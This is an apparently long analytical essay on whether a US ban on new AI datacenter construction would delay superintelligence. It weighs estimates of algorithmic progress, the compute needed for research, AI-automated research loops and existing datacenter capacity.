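The superintelligence bill that Sanders and Casar announced in September comes closer to a plan. Sanders's office says the bill would create a cabinet-level agency to monitor the most advanced AI systems from development onward and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities.

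If Congress passed that bill, however, it would pause advanced AI development directly, so a construction ban would add much less. The ban would matter most if Congress could pass it first, perhaps because voters were angry about electricity bills, and then use the delay to pass the harder law.

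## How much less compute the same capability needs each year

Leahy and Alfour expect AI companies to get around a ban partly through better algorithms. How much that would help depends on how fast algorithms improve. The earlier formula for the wait once hardware stops growing everywhere, log R / log a, represents this yearly improvement as a. The invented examples set a at 2, while published estimates for language models run from about 1.6 to 60. If superintelligence needed 1,024 times today's effective compute, the wait would be about 15 years with a at 1.6 and less than two years with a at 60.

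### What the estimates measure

Researchers express algorithmic progress, whether from better methods or better data, as the factor by which the compute needed for the same capability falls each year. If one company used 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain test score, and another reached the same score a year later with 10²³, the factor was 10.

To estimate the rate, a researcher needs to know how much compute went into each model, how capable the model is, and when it came out. AI companies often keep the amount of compute secret, and capability is hard to track for long because models soon get nearly full marks on any one test. Anson Ho reviewed the estimates in 2026 for Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI. The review, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, attributes most of the uncertainty to this lack of data.

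Some estimates measure catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that somebody has already reached. Others try to measure frontier progress, how much further the leading developers could get with the same compute. Nobody has reached superintelligence, so how long a ban would delay it depends mainly on frontier progress. Catch-up progress is easier to measure because it only requires comparing existing models. Measuring frontier progress requires estimating what older methods would have achieved with far more compute than anyone gave them.

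### Estimates from 3x to 60x a year

The best-known estimate, about 3x a year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho and colleagues. They started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a language model's error L from its number of parameters N (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and the amount of training data D:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

E is the error that remains however large the model gets, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. To represent algorithmic progress, the paper multiplies N and D by factors that rise exponentially with the year, so that a model from 2020 counts as larger than a model of the same size from 2015. It then fits the growth rates to hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023.

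The 95 percent interval, recalculated on newer data, is 1.5x to 64x. The method also assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms and data at any one time, which Ho now calls clearly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be up to nine times slower.

Several other figures are also near 3x or 4x, including a guess of 4x by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that they agree largely by coincidence. One of them, for example, measures the cost to companies of running a finished model rather than training one.

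Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about 6x a year. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale, and then related each model's capability C to its training compute F:

C = k log F + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models in one family share the same methods and differ mainly in compute. It averaged 0.168 across the three. Fixing k at this value gives b for every other model, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. That rise cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

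The weak point in the formula is k, which is estimated from only 12 models. Using Llama 2 alone gives a rate of about 4x a year, using Llama 3.1 alone gives about 20x, and the full range is 1x to 50x. If k is too low, the formula understates how much of the improvement came from compute and overstates how much came from algorithms.

Frontier capability has been rising by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Using the formula, Ho and colleagues calculate that if training compute stopped growing, better algorithms and data would still add about 0.3 units a year (with a range of 0.1 to 0.5), which is about half the recent rate. This supports Leahy and Alfour's claim that algorithms have mattered about as much as scaling, provided that algorithms would keep improving at the same pace.

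The highest estimates are for catch-up progress. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), written by Aaron Scher and published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimates this progress at a dozen capability levels on an index that averages ten tests. For each level, Scher fitted a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model had. The slope of the line gives how many times less compute was needed each year. The median across the levels was 16x, and an average weighted toward the levels he trusted most was about 60x.

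Each line fits only two to eight models, so a single unusual model can tilt it. The slope was about 2x a year at one level and nearly 30,000x at another. The steepest line begins with Grok 3, from Elon Musk's xAI, which took an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less. As Scher acknowledges, algorithms had not become ten times better in that week. When he removed Grok 3 and another high-compute model, the average fell to 44x, but the median stayed at 16x. His best guess is 20x, with an 80 percent interval from 2x to 200x.

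Scher's figures are higher partly because they cover a later period, 2023 to 2025, and more of the training process. The 3x estimate covers only pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Scher's figures also include some gains from post-training, when developers teach the model to follow instructions and reason.

Scher's figures are also a poor guide to frontier progress for other reasons. Developers may have prepared recent models for the tests in the index. Many of these models also reason at length before they answer, which uses more inference compute, and Scher doesn't count this. He replies that inference usually costs too little to matter for dangerous uses, and cites a study in which AI systems developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each.

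In his 2026 review for Epoch AI, Ho guessed that the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of about 10 each year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. He added that his guess might change from one day to the next. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, quotes a range of 3 to 60. He concludes that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research as well as hardware.

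### From $43,000 to $73

Leahy and Alfour take their GPT-2 example from Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, and describe the fall in training cost as "more than a five-hundred fold improvement in training efficiency". Karpathy's own account, *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (2026), compares costs. By his figures, OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours, which cost $43,000 at $8 an hour per chip. Karpathy beat GPT-2's combined score on 22 tests for $73, using a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips for about three hours at about $24 an hour.

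The cost fell by a factor of about 590 in seven years, or 2.5x a year. Karpathy credits better hardware, software and algorithms together. If the computing power that a dollar buys rose by 1.3x a year, hardware would account for a factor of about 6 over the seven years (1.3⁷), and everything else for a factor of about 94, or 1.9x a year.

The yearly rate doesn't depend much on how fast we assume hardware improved. If hardware improved by 1.2x a year, the remaining improvement is about 2.1x a year, and if hardware improved by 1.5x, it is about 1.7x. The seven-year total changes much more, from about 164x to about 34x. The remainder still includes software that gets more operations per second out of the same chip, which isn't algorithmic progress in the strict sense, but a company with a fixed stock of chips would still benefit from it.

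The GPT-2 example therefore suggests a much slower rate than Leahy and Alfour's five-hundred-fold figure, and a slower rate than most of the formal estimates. The real rate may be faster, because Karpathy thinks he has underestimated the fall. In March 2026 he and a contributor cut the training run from 2.76 hours to 2.02 by switching to a different dataset.

An easy target also tends to make algorithmic progress look small, as Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains for image recognition. Better algorithms save little compute on a target that early developers could have reached with somewhat more of it, whereas a hard target might have taken them an impossible amount. The best-known figure for image recognition is based on AlexNet, a system from 2012. By 2019, the compute needed to match it had fallen 44-fold, or about 1.7x a year.

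Progress on small language models has been faster recently. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, analyzed a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed level of error as quickly as possible. From May 2024 to March 2026, 36 contributors cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold gain, or about 6.5x a year. According to *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, nearly all of the gain came from doing fewer operations. But METR warns that training such a small model probably looks very different from training one with more than 100 billion parameters.

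### Matching an old model and building a new one

Even if the GPT-2 example measured algorithms alone, it would be weak evidence about superintelligence. OpenAI had already achieved GPT-2's score, so Karpathy knew it was possible. He could also use seven years of methods and data, mostly from people trying to build something better than GPT-2. A company trying to build the first superintelligence would have no finished example to copy and would not know in advance which methods work.

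Developers can also use an existing model to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation. Researchers trained an early example, DistilBERT, to imitate a larger language model called BERT. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities and took 3 percent of the training compute, but that figure leaves out the compute used to train BERT itself. If the largest model so far took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, distillation could help other developers match it with much less compute, but it would not let anyone use 10²⁵ FLOP to build a more capable one.

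The catch-up rate matters more for how quickly dangerous capabilities spread, because it affects how soon a small developer could match today's best model and how long a limit on compute could prevent that. Barnett worries that a single consumer chip might eventually be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, at which point governments could no longer control AI through hardware.

Frontier progress isn't necessarily slower than catch-up. Scher points out that extra compute may bring rapidly diminishing returns at the frontier. If a small improvement in capability would otherwise take a vast amount of compute, an algorithm that delivers the same improvement counts as a very large gain in efficiency.

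### Gains that appear only at large scale

The high estimates also look suspicious because the known inventions don't seem big enough to explain them. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. If efficiency had improved 10x a year, it would have risen about a million-fold between the two models. Ho finds that hard to believe because their designs aren't that different.

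The 2024 estimate implies that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the sources of this gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They removed or replaced individual improvements in a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error. Most improvements were worth less than 2x. Multiplied together, the separate gains would make the modern model 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network researchers used before 2017, but when the team tested all the improvements together, the gain was only 7.9x. Including published estimates for things they couldn't test well, such as better data, brought the total at small scale to about 76x.

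They traced most of the missing gain to changes that help more as compute grows. The main one is the switch from LSTMs to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. In their experiments, a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI.

Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for training compute in 2023, where switching to an early version of the Transformer would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between larger models and more data, contributed a further factor of 3.7, and improvements that work equally well at any scale contributed 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360x over the whole period, or 2.1x a year. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer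 and Chinchilla scaling, whose gains depend on the amount of compute used, account for 88 percent of the total.

Much of the apparent progress from new algorithms may therefore have come from using a few old ones with more compute. If a ban froze the size of training runs, companies would keep the Transformer's advantage at their current scale, but it would stop growing. Further gains would have to come from new methods or data that don't require more compute. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

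They also show that the measured rate depends on the model used for comparison. For a series of modern models that use more compute each year, the efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by 63 percent a year, while the advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at 2x. AI companies already use Transformers, so a rate measured against an LSTM could greatly overstate what they would gain during a freeze.

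*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same point with an extreme case. Researchers usually assume that capability tracks effective compute, so that doubling the quality of the algorithms helps as much as doubling training compute. In the extreme case, if a company didn't have enough training compute to use better algorithms, even a large improvement in algorithms would have no effect until the company acquired more compute.

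The evidence that gains depend on scale is still thin. Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiments at or below about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and their result for 2023 is an extrapolation over several orders of magnitude. A 6.5-fold gap also remains between their total and the 2024 estimate. Their experiments did not test the effect of data, and the period they studied ends before reasoning models, which by another estimate were equivalent to a 10x increase in pre-training compute.

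Scale also can't easily explain why AI models improved in the year before Ho's review, when training compute grew little. Ho thinks better data is the more likely reason. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), by Beren Millidge, argues this more generally.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public training methods from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public datasets from the same years, and trained small models with the combinations. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data gave a 12x efficiency gain over the oldest, while the newest methods gave 3.7x. With both, efficiency rose by only 1.57x a year.

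That is the lowest of the recent estimates, and probably too low for frontier models. Patel and Han used easy tests and left out post-training and AI-generated training data. Their models may also have been too small to benefit from some of the methods. If most progress does come from data, more of it might continue during a hardware freeze, because a company can select better text without building larger models. But Patel and Han suspect that careful selection helps large models less than small ones, and the gains from repeatedly filtering the internet are limited.

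### Effective compute on fixed hardware

The table shows how a company's effective compute would grow at three of these rates if its hardware stayed the same. Each figure is a multiple of the company's effective compute when the freeze began.

| Yearly gain | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3x | 3 | 27 | 243 |
| 6x | 6 | 216 | 7,776 |
| 16x | 16 | 4,096 | about 1 million |

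All of these figures assume that algorithms would improve as fast during a freeze as before it, which supporters of a ban dispute. The 16x row uses a catch-up rate, so it is a better guide to how quickly others could match today's models than to how quickly the leading companies could surpass them. For those companies, 3x or 6x is easier to defend, and even 3x may be too high if much of the past gain came from scale. Five years would multiply effective compute by about 41 at the 2.1x a year that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed, and by less than 10 at Patel and Han's 1.57x.

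## Whether algorithms keep improving when compute stops growing

If algorithms keep improving 3x a year, they will improve 243-fold in five years. That assumes researchers find improvements as fast on a fixed stock of chips as they did while their compute was growing. Nobody has observed a leading AI company go several years without adding chips, so the evidence is indirect and comes from how much compute past discoveries took, economic models of research, and early signs of how much research AI systems can do themselves.

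### What past discoveries cost

Many of the algorithms in recent language models took little compute to invent. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the operations used in all the original paper's experiments and noted the speed of the hardware. Inventing the Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations (FLOP), on a single machine less than a tenth as fast as one H100.

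Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no computing operations to develop. They do the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers can check the result without training a whole model. Some still need many chips for a short time. For example, ZeRO, a method for spreading a training run across many chips, was developed on hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a strict legal cap. About half would have fit within the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and about half would have been possible on a single machine with eight H100s, which Karpathy used to match GPT-2 in three hours. Barnett concludes that compute caps are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically unless governments combine them with other measures.

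A construction ban is far looser than either cap, because every company would keep the chips it already had. If researchers could have made half of these discoveries on one machine, companies with enormous datacenters could presumably keep making them for a long time.

However, discoveries are starting to require more compute. Excluding innovations that took almost no operations, the number of operations used per innovation grew by about 2.5x a year (95 percent interval 1.9x to 3.4x). The speed of the hardware used grew by about 2.1x a year, while the computing power that a dollar buys rose by only about 1.3x, so researchers were also spending more. If these trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will need about 1,000 H100s. Barnett notes that this is still 10 to 100 times less than companies used to train frontier models in 2025.

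Under a ban, a company would therefore still have enough compute to make any one discovery, but it might not be able to pursue as many at once. For example, a company with 100,000 H100s for research when a freeze begins in 2028 could run 100 projects of the median size at the same time. If the hardware each project needs keeps growing at 2.1x a year, the same chips would support only about ten by 2031.

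Researchers may not need as much compute as they use. Barnett found that researchers with access to faster hardware also used more operations, so some of the growth in compute use may reflect what was available. He expects researchers under a compute cap to run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier, and look for methods that need less compute.

Barnett's totals cover only the experiments that researchers published, so they miss the ideas that failed. If 20 ideas fail for every one that works, and each takes the same amount of compute to test, then a discovery really takes 21 times the published amount. The totals also often omit follow-up work to check that a method still helps in large models, and they leave out the private methods of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Barnett calls his figures a lower bound on the compute that researchers used, though the researchers might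 have managed with less.

Counting innovations also treats them all as equally important. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gain since 2012 to the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling, and both help more as compute grows. Researchers could easily have invented the Transformer under either of Barnett's caps, but they would have had only the modest advantage it gives in small models, and they might not have realized how much better it was with more compute.

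Barnett's list covers only pre-training. Some improvements need no training, such as better instructions for a model, or software that lets it use tools and check its own work. Developers can test these by running a finished model. A construction ban would slow this work only by making chips scarcer.

A ban might also change what researchers look for. Some people doubt that language models can become superintelligent, however large they get. If they are right, the money and talent going into larger models are partly a distraction, and a ban could push companies to find the right approach sooner. But the boom in language models has drawn so much money into AI that rival approaches may be better funded than they would be without it.

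### A model in which progress depends on compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) reached a very different conclusion from Barnett's in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They studied the time horizon, a measure of AI capability developed at METR. A model with a 50 percent time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while the compute used for research and training also grew at a steady rate.

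Their theory begins with the assumption that the time horizon Y depends on effective compute, with C for training compute and A for algorithmic efficiency:

Y = F(A × C)

They then borrow an equation from the economics of research to describe how algorithms improve. Here E is experiment compute:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The number λ measures how much extra experiment compute speeds up research, and β measures how much harder improvements become as researchers use up the easier ideas. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, A, is proportional to E^λ/A^β, where E is experiment compute. This rate stays constant only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, which means algorithmic efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as experiment compute. If experiment compute stops growing, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency gradually falls toward zero.

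In this model, more compute improves AI directly, through larger training runs, and indirectly, through experiments that lead to better algorithms. Since the time horizon and compute have both grown steadily, Whitfill and colleagues infer that a 1 percent rise in effective compute always lengthens the time horizon by the same percentage, γ. If training and experiment compute grow at the same rate, then:

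growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this theory on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in one family use the same algorithms and differ mainly in training compute, so their time horizons should rise with compute along a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The researchers mostly estimated the time horizons from scores on other tests. After allowing for differences between families and tests, a single slope explained about 91 percent of the variation across 30 data points, and about 95 percent once they adjusted for models that had too little or too much training data for their size. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute lengthens the time horizon about 2.8-fold if the algorithms stay the same.

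The result supports the first equation but has no bearing on the second. Algorithms don't change within a family of models, so comparing models in the same family can't show whether better algorithms depend on experiment compute. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive even for the first equation, because it covers only two families and the gains seemed to level off slightly in the largest models.

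OpenAI's own spending projections imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. If so, under the theory, AI systems would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. They would reach an 80 percent success rate on those tasks seven years later than on the old trend. Delays are longer for harder tasks because more of the progress toward them has to happen after growth slows. If the leveling off in the largest models is real, the delays would be longer, with week-long tasks arriving seven years late instead of two.

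The forecast assumes that OpenAI's compute keeps growing, but more slowly, for financial reasons unrelated to a ban. A complete halt in growth would cause a longer delay, but a ban would be responsible only for the delay beyond what OpenAI's own plans would already cause.

The main theory also assumes that algorithmic progress is limited only by compute, not by the number of researchers. When Whitfill and colleagues added OpenAI's human staff growth to the model, halving compute growth cut time horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. By the same arithmetic, stopping compute growth altogether would eventually cut time horizon growth by about 90 percent. A time horizon that had doubled every seven months would then take almost six years to double.

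Progress would take time to slow that much. Suppose that algorithms are improving at 3x a year when a freeze begins, that progress depends only on experiment compute, and that β is 1, so each doubling of efficiency makes the next twice as hard. Algorithmic efficiency would then rise by a fixed amount each year, about 1.1 times its starting level. A company would need nearly 14 years to make its effective compute 16 times larger, compared with about two and a half years if algorithms kept improving at 3x a year.

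Barnett's evidence is compatible with this model. He measured the compute used to develop successful ideas, which can be small even if the pace of discovery depends on how many experiments researchers can run. A freeze would limit how many ideas they could try. Still, his evidence makes it unlikely that algorithmic progress would stop soon after datacenter construction stopped.

### Why a halt in 2027 differs so much from one in 2029

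One of the main ways a ban could fail is through a software feedback loop, in which AI systems improve AI algorithms fast enough to speed up the development of their own successors without more hardware. Whitfill and colleagues' model excludes such a loop because it assumes that no amount of research labor can make up for missing compute. The long delays it predicts are therefore no evidence that a loop won't happen, and Whitfill and colleagues accept that their forecasts would stop being accurate if one began.

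*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a model from the AI Futures Project that allows for AI systems speeding up AI research. The model forecasts milestones on the way to superintelligence. One is the Automated Coder, which the project defines as the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

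Informal runs of this model estimate what would happen if experiment and training compute stopped growing. They use parameters from Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters. If compute keeps growing, the Automated Coder arrives in 2030 and superintelligence about 16 months later. If compute stops growing at the start of 2027, the Automated Coder doesn't arrive until 2039. If it stops growing at the start of 2029, the Automated Coder arrives in March 2031, only about a year later than if growth had continued.

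| Model | Compute growth | Milestone | Without the change | With it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Slows from about 2028 | Month-long tasks, half the time | 2029 | 2033 |
| AI Futures Model | Stops at start of 2027 | Automated Coder | 2030 | 2039 |
| AI Futures Model | Stops at start of 2027 | Superintelligence | 2031 | After 2044 |
| AI Futures Model | Stops at start of 2029 | Automated Coder | 2030 | March 2031 |
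| AI Futures Model | Stops at start of 2029 | Superintelligence | 2031 | About 2035 |

Timing matters because the shortage of chips builds gradually. Experiment compute has been growing about 3x a year, so one year after a halt, researchers would have a third of the experiment compute they would otherwise have had, and after three years, about a twenty-seventh. The model is based on the assumption, drawn from interviews and surveys, that ten times more experiment compute increases research effort (the combined contribution of researchers and experiments to better algorithms) by a factor of about 2.5. On that assumption, research effort would be at about 65 percent of its normal level after one year and 27 percent after three.

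If the Automated Coder is only 14 months away when the halt begins, most of the work toward it is already done, and researchers finish the rest before the shortage becomes severe. If it is three years away, the shortage has time to grow, and each delay lets it grow further. If experiment compute kept growing at 3x a year, companies would also have nine times as much in 2029 as in 2027.

The nine-year delay follows from a rough calculation. Larger training runs account for about half of AI progress and better algorithms for the other half. A halt ends the gains from larger runs. It also removes about 70 percent of the growth in research effort, leaving only the growth that comes from hiring, so algorithmic progress gradually slows toward 30 percent of its normal pace. Over the first 12 years, algorithmic progress averages about half its normal pace. Total progress therefore averages about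 a quarter of its normal pace, so what would have taken three years takes about 12, a delay of nine years.

The late halt delays superintelligence by almost four years, much more than it delays the Automated Coder. The period between the two grows from 16 months to about four years. In the model, AI systems that can do all the coding still need chips to test their ideas. People who want time for safety research might value this delay most, because they would already have powerful AI systems to help them.

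But the halt may need to start earlier than these dates suggest. In early 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project. If he is right, even a halt at the start of 2027, which is sooner than Congress is likely to pass a ban, would begin only about 18 months before the milestone. That is much closer to the model's late halt than to its early one, so the delay might be nearer to one year than nine.

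The runs also assume that compute stops growing completely, which neither the narrow ban nor the Sanders bill would achieve. The delays in the table are therefore estimates of what a complete halt could achieve, rather than forecasts for either ban.

### A one-year freeze and an open-ended one

The critics who expect a one-year freeze to delay AI by only a few months don't show a calculation, but the assumptions behind the AI Futures runs imply a similar delay. If compute stopped growing for a year and then grew at its old rate, companies would remain a year behind on hardware. If larger training runs account for half of progress, this would delay AI by about six months. The experiments researchers couldn't run would eventually lengthen the delay by up to four more months. A compute overhang could shorten it.

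So a delay of "months" is plausible for a one-year freeze, but that estimate is a poor guide to the open-ended Sanders bill, because the shortage of compute would keep growing as long as the ban lasted.

Taking away chips that companies already have, which the Sanders bill wouldn't do, would slow them much more than a freeze. In a modified version of the AI Futures Model, a company whose research compute drops tenfold and then stays fixed takes about six times as long to get from one milestone to the next as a company whose compute stays fixed at its original level, with an 80 percent interval from 3.5 to 8 times. The slowdown is less than tenfold because the company keeps the models it has already trained and can still find better algorithms.

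### Whether AI researchers can make up for missing chips

A company that can't buy more chips might still get far more research done if AI systems do the work of human researchers. Whether this would defeat a ban depends on whether extra labor can replace compute in AI research.

Suppose a company has 100 researchers sharing a fixed number of chips, and AI gives it the equivalent of 10,000 researchers. If progress comes mainly from testing ideas, most of the new researchers would be waiting for chips. But if they could work out in advance which ideas would fail, they would need fewer tests and could make more discoveries with the same chips.

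Economists use the elasticity of substitution to describe how well labor can replace compute. If it is above 1, enough AI labor can make up for any shortage of compute. If it is below 1, a shortage of compute limits progress no matter how much labor is added. We can't tell from past growth which is true, because AI companies have increased their staff and compute at the same time.

A common simplification sets the elasticity at exactly 1. Whitfill and colleagues use it when they add labor to their model, so that research effort depends on E^(1−α) × L^α, where L is labor. They cite Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimate that α is about 0.67 at OpenAI. If that value held for very large changes, 100 times more labor would increase research effort about 22-fold on the same chips.

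The benefit is far smaller in the AI Futures Model, which assumes that 100 times more coding labor only about doubles research effort, and that no amount of coding labor alone could increase it more than 15-fold. The two figures measure different things, because research also involves deciding what to test and interpreting the results. The model treats this judgment separately, and its estimate of how far AI systems could surpass the best human researchers at it is a guess.

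Early evidence from AI companies suggests that compute limits the benefit. In its system card for Claude Mythos, which describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its overall research and development by "well short of" 2x. In a July note, METR (2026) explained that Anthropic's researchers could still be working more than twice as fast, because research and development also depends on compute. METR guesses that overall progress will double when researchers are about 3.5 times as productive. This implies an α of about 0.55, between the other two estimates.

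Researchers' productivity gains are also hard to measure. METR warns that the amount of code they produce may be misleading, because AI systems may write more than twice as much code as a person would for the same purpose. AI may also speed people up more than 20-fold on minor programs that nobody would have written before and that are worth only 5 to 20 percent as much as ordinary code.

### When a feedback loop would keep going

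Whitfill and colleagues' equations can also show when AI research would accelerate on fixed hardware. Suppose AI systems do all the research and experiment compute is frozen. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(αλ−β).

Each improvement makes the next one come faster if αλ is greater than β, and more slowly if it is smaller. The same estimates for OpenAI put λ/β at about 0.95. Multiplying that by an α of 0.67 gives an αλ/β of about 0.64, below the threshold of 1 for acceleration. AI researchers would therefore keep progress going for longer, but it would still slow down.

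That conclusion could easily be wrong, because better algorithms can make AI researchers more capable as well as reduce the compute needed to run them. If doubling algorithmic efficiency quadrupled useful research labor, the figure would be about 1.27 instead of 0.64, and progress would accelerate.

The table shows how much algorithmic efficiency would grow on fixed hardware in each case. All four rows start at 3x a year. The last three also set β at 1 for illustration, so they show how sensitive the outcome is and aren't forecasts.

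| Assumption | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Progress continues at 3x a year | 3 | 27 | 243 |
| Only experiment compute matters | 2.1 | 4.3 | 6.5 |
| Doubling efficiency doubles AI labor | 2.5 | 8.7 | 20 |
| Doubling efficiency quadruples AI labor | 3.7 | about 4,600 | no finite value |

In the last row, the formula goes to infinity after just over three years. Real progress would hit some other limit first, but a ban that began shortly before such a loop would do little to stop it. In the second and third rows, a ban would slow progress a lot.

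AI systems that do research run on chips that could otherwise be used for experiments, so a shortage of compute would slow automated research more than human research. By one rough estimate, losing four fifths of its compute would slow a company's algorithmic progress by a factor of about 2 if people did the research, and about 3.5 if AI systems did all of it. Automation could therefore make companies' existing chips more valuable and losing them more damaging.

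### What would settle the dispute

The estimates are similar for a modest loss of compute. With a tenth of the experiment compute, research effort would fall by a factor of about 2.5 under the AI Futures Project's assumptions and about 2.1 under the OpenAI estimate. The estimates differ much more on how far AI labor could make up for that loss.

An AI company could test this by giving several research teams the same number of chips for experiments but very different amounts of AI labor, then measuring how far each team reduced the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. The company would also have to try the best methods in a large model, since gains in small models may not carry over to large ones. If a team with 100 times more AI labor made progress 20 times as fast, a construction ban would probably cause only a short delay. If it made progress only two or three times as fast,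 the long delays in the forecasting models would be much more believable.

Observing an actual freeze would take longer. After one year, the first three rows of the table differ by less than a factor of 1.5, which is too little to detect when estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.6x to 60x a year. The differences would be easier to see after three years, but by then a fast feedback loop might already have produced superintelligence.

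Anthropic's reports could provide an earlier sign. If α stays at about 0.55, overall research should go about 3.6 times as fast when AI makes researchers ten times as productive. A speedup of only about two times would mean that the company was short of compute and that a ban would have more effect. A speedup of seven or eight times would mean that AI labor was replacing compute, which would strongly support Leahy and Alfour's expectation that better algorithms would get around a ban.

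## What could be done with the datacenters already built

Leahy and Alfour also expect existing datacenters to run increasingly powerful models, "potentially including ASI", as algorithms improve. Neither the narrow ban nor the Sanders bill would shut these sites down, so companies could use them in new ways.

### The hardware in place

Researchers often count AI hardware in H100-equivalents (H100e). A chip that does 2.3 times as many operations per second as Nvidia's H100 counts as 2.3 H100e (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Owners*).

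Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States, which implies an American stock of about 14.5 million H100e. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, updated in November 2026, reports that compute capacity grows 2.6x a year. If the American stock grows at that rate, it will reach about 38 million H100e by the end of 2026.

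The power figures are rougher. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, AI hardware worldwide draws about as much electricity as New York State, where demand peaks at around 31 gigawatts. If American hardware is about as efficient as the rest, it draws roughly 22 gigawatts.

Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Frontier model developers often rent their chips from these five. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips at that time, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's superintelligence lab 1 million and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI 0.6 million.

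The table lists the largest sites that Epoch AI was tracking in late November 2026. IT power is the electricity available to the computing hardware, not counting what is used for cooling.

| Site | Owner | IT power (megawatts) | H100e | H100e per megawatt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle (used by Anthropic) | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
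| Stargate Abilene (used by OpenAI) | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |

Epoch AI derives these figures from satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects about four in five of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The figures also go out of date quickly. Earlier in November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) listed Colossus 2 at only 946 megawatts.

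### A training run at one site

The number of operations in a training run is easy to estimate:

training operations = chips × operations per second × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of the chips' maximum speed that a run achieves. It is always well below 100 percent because chips spend some of their time waiting for data or for each other. The example below assumes 30 percent.

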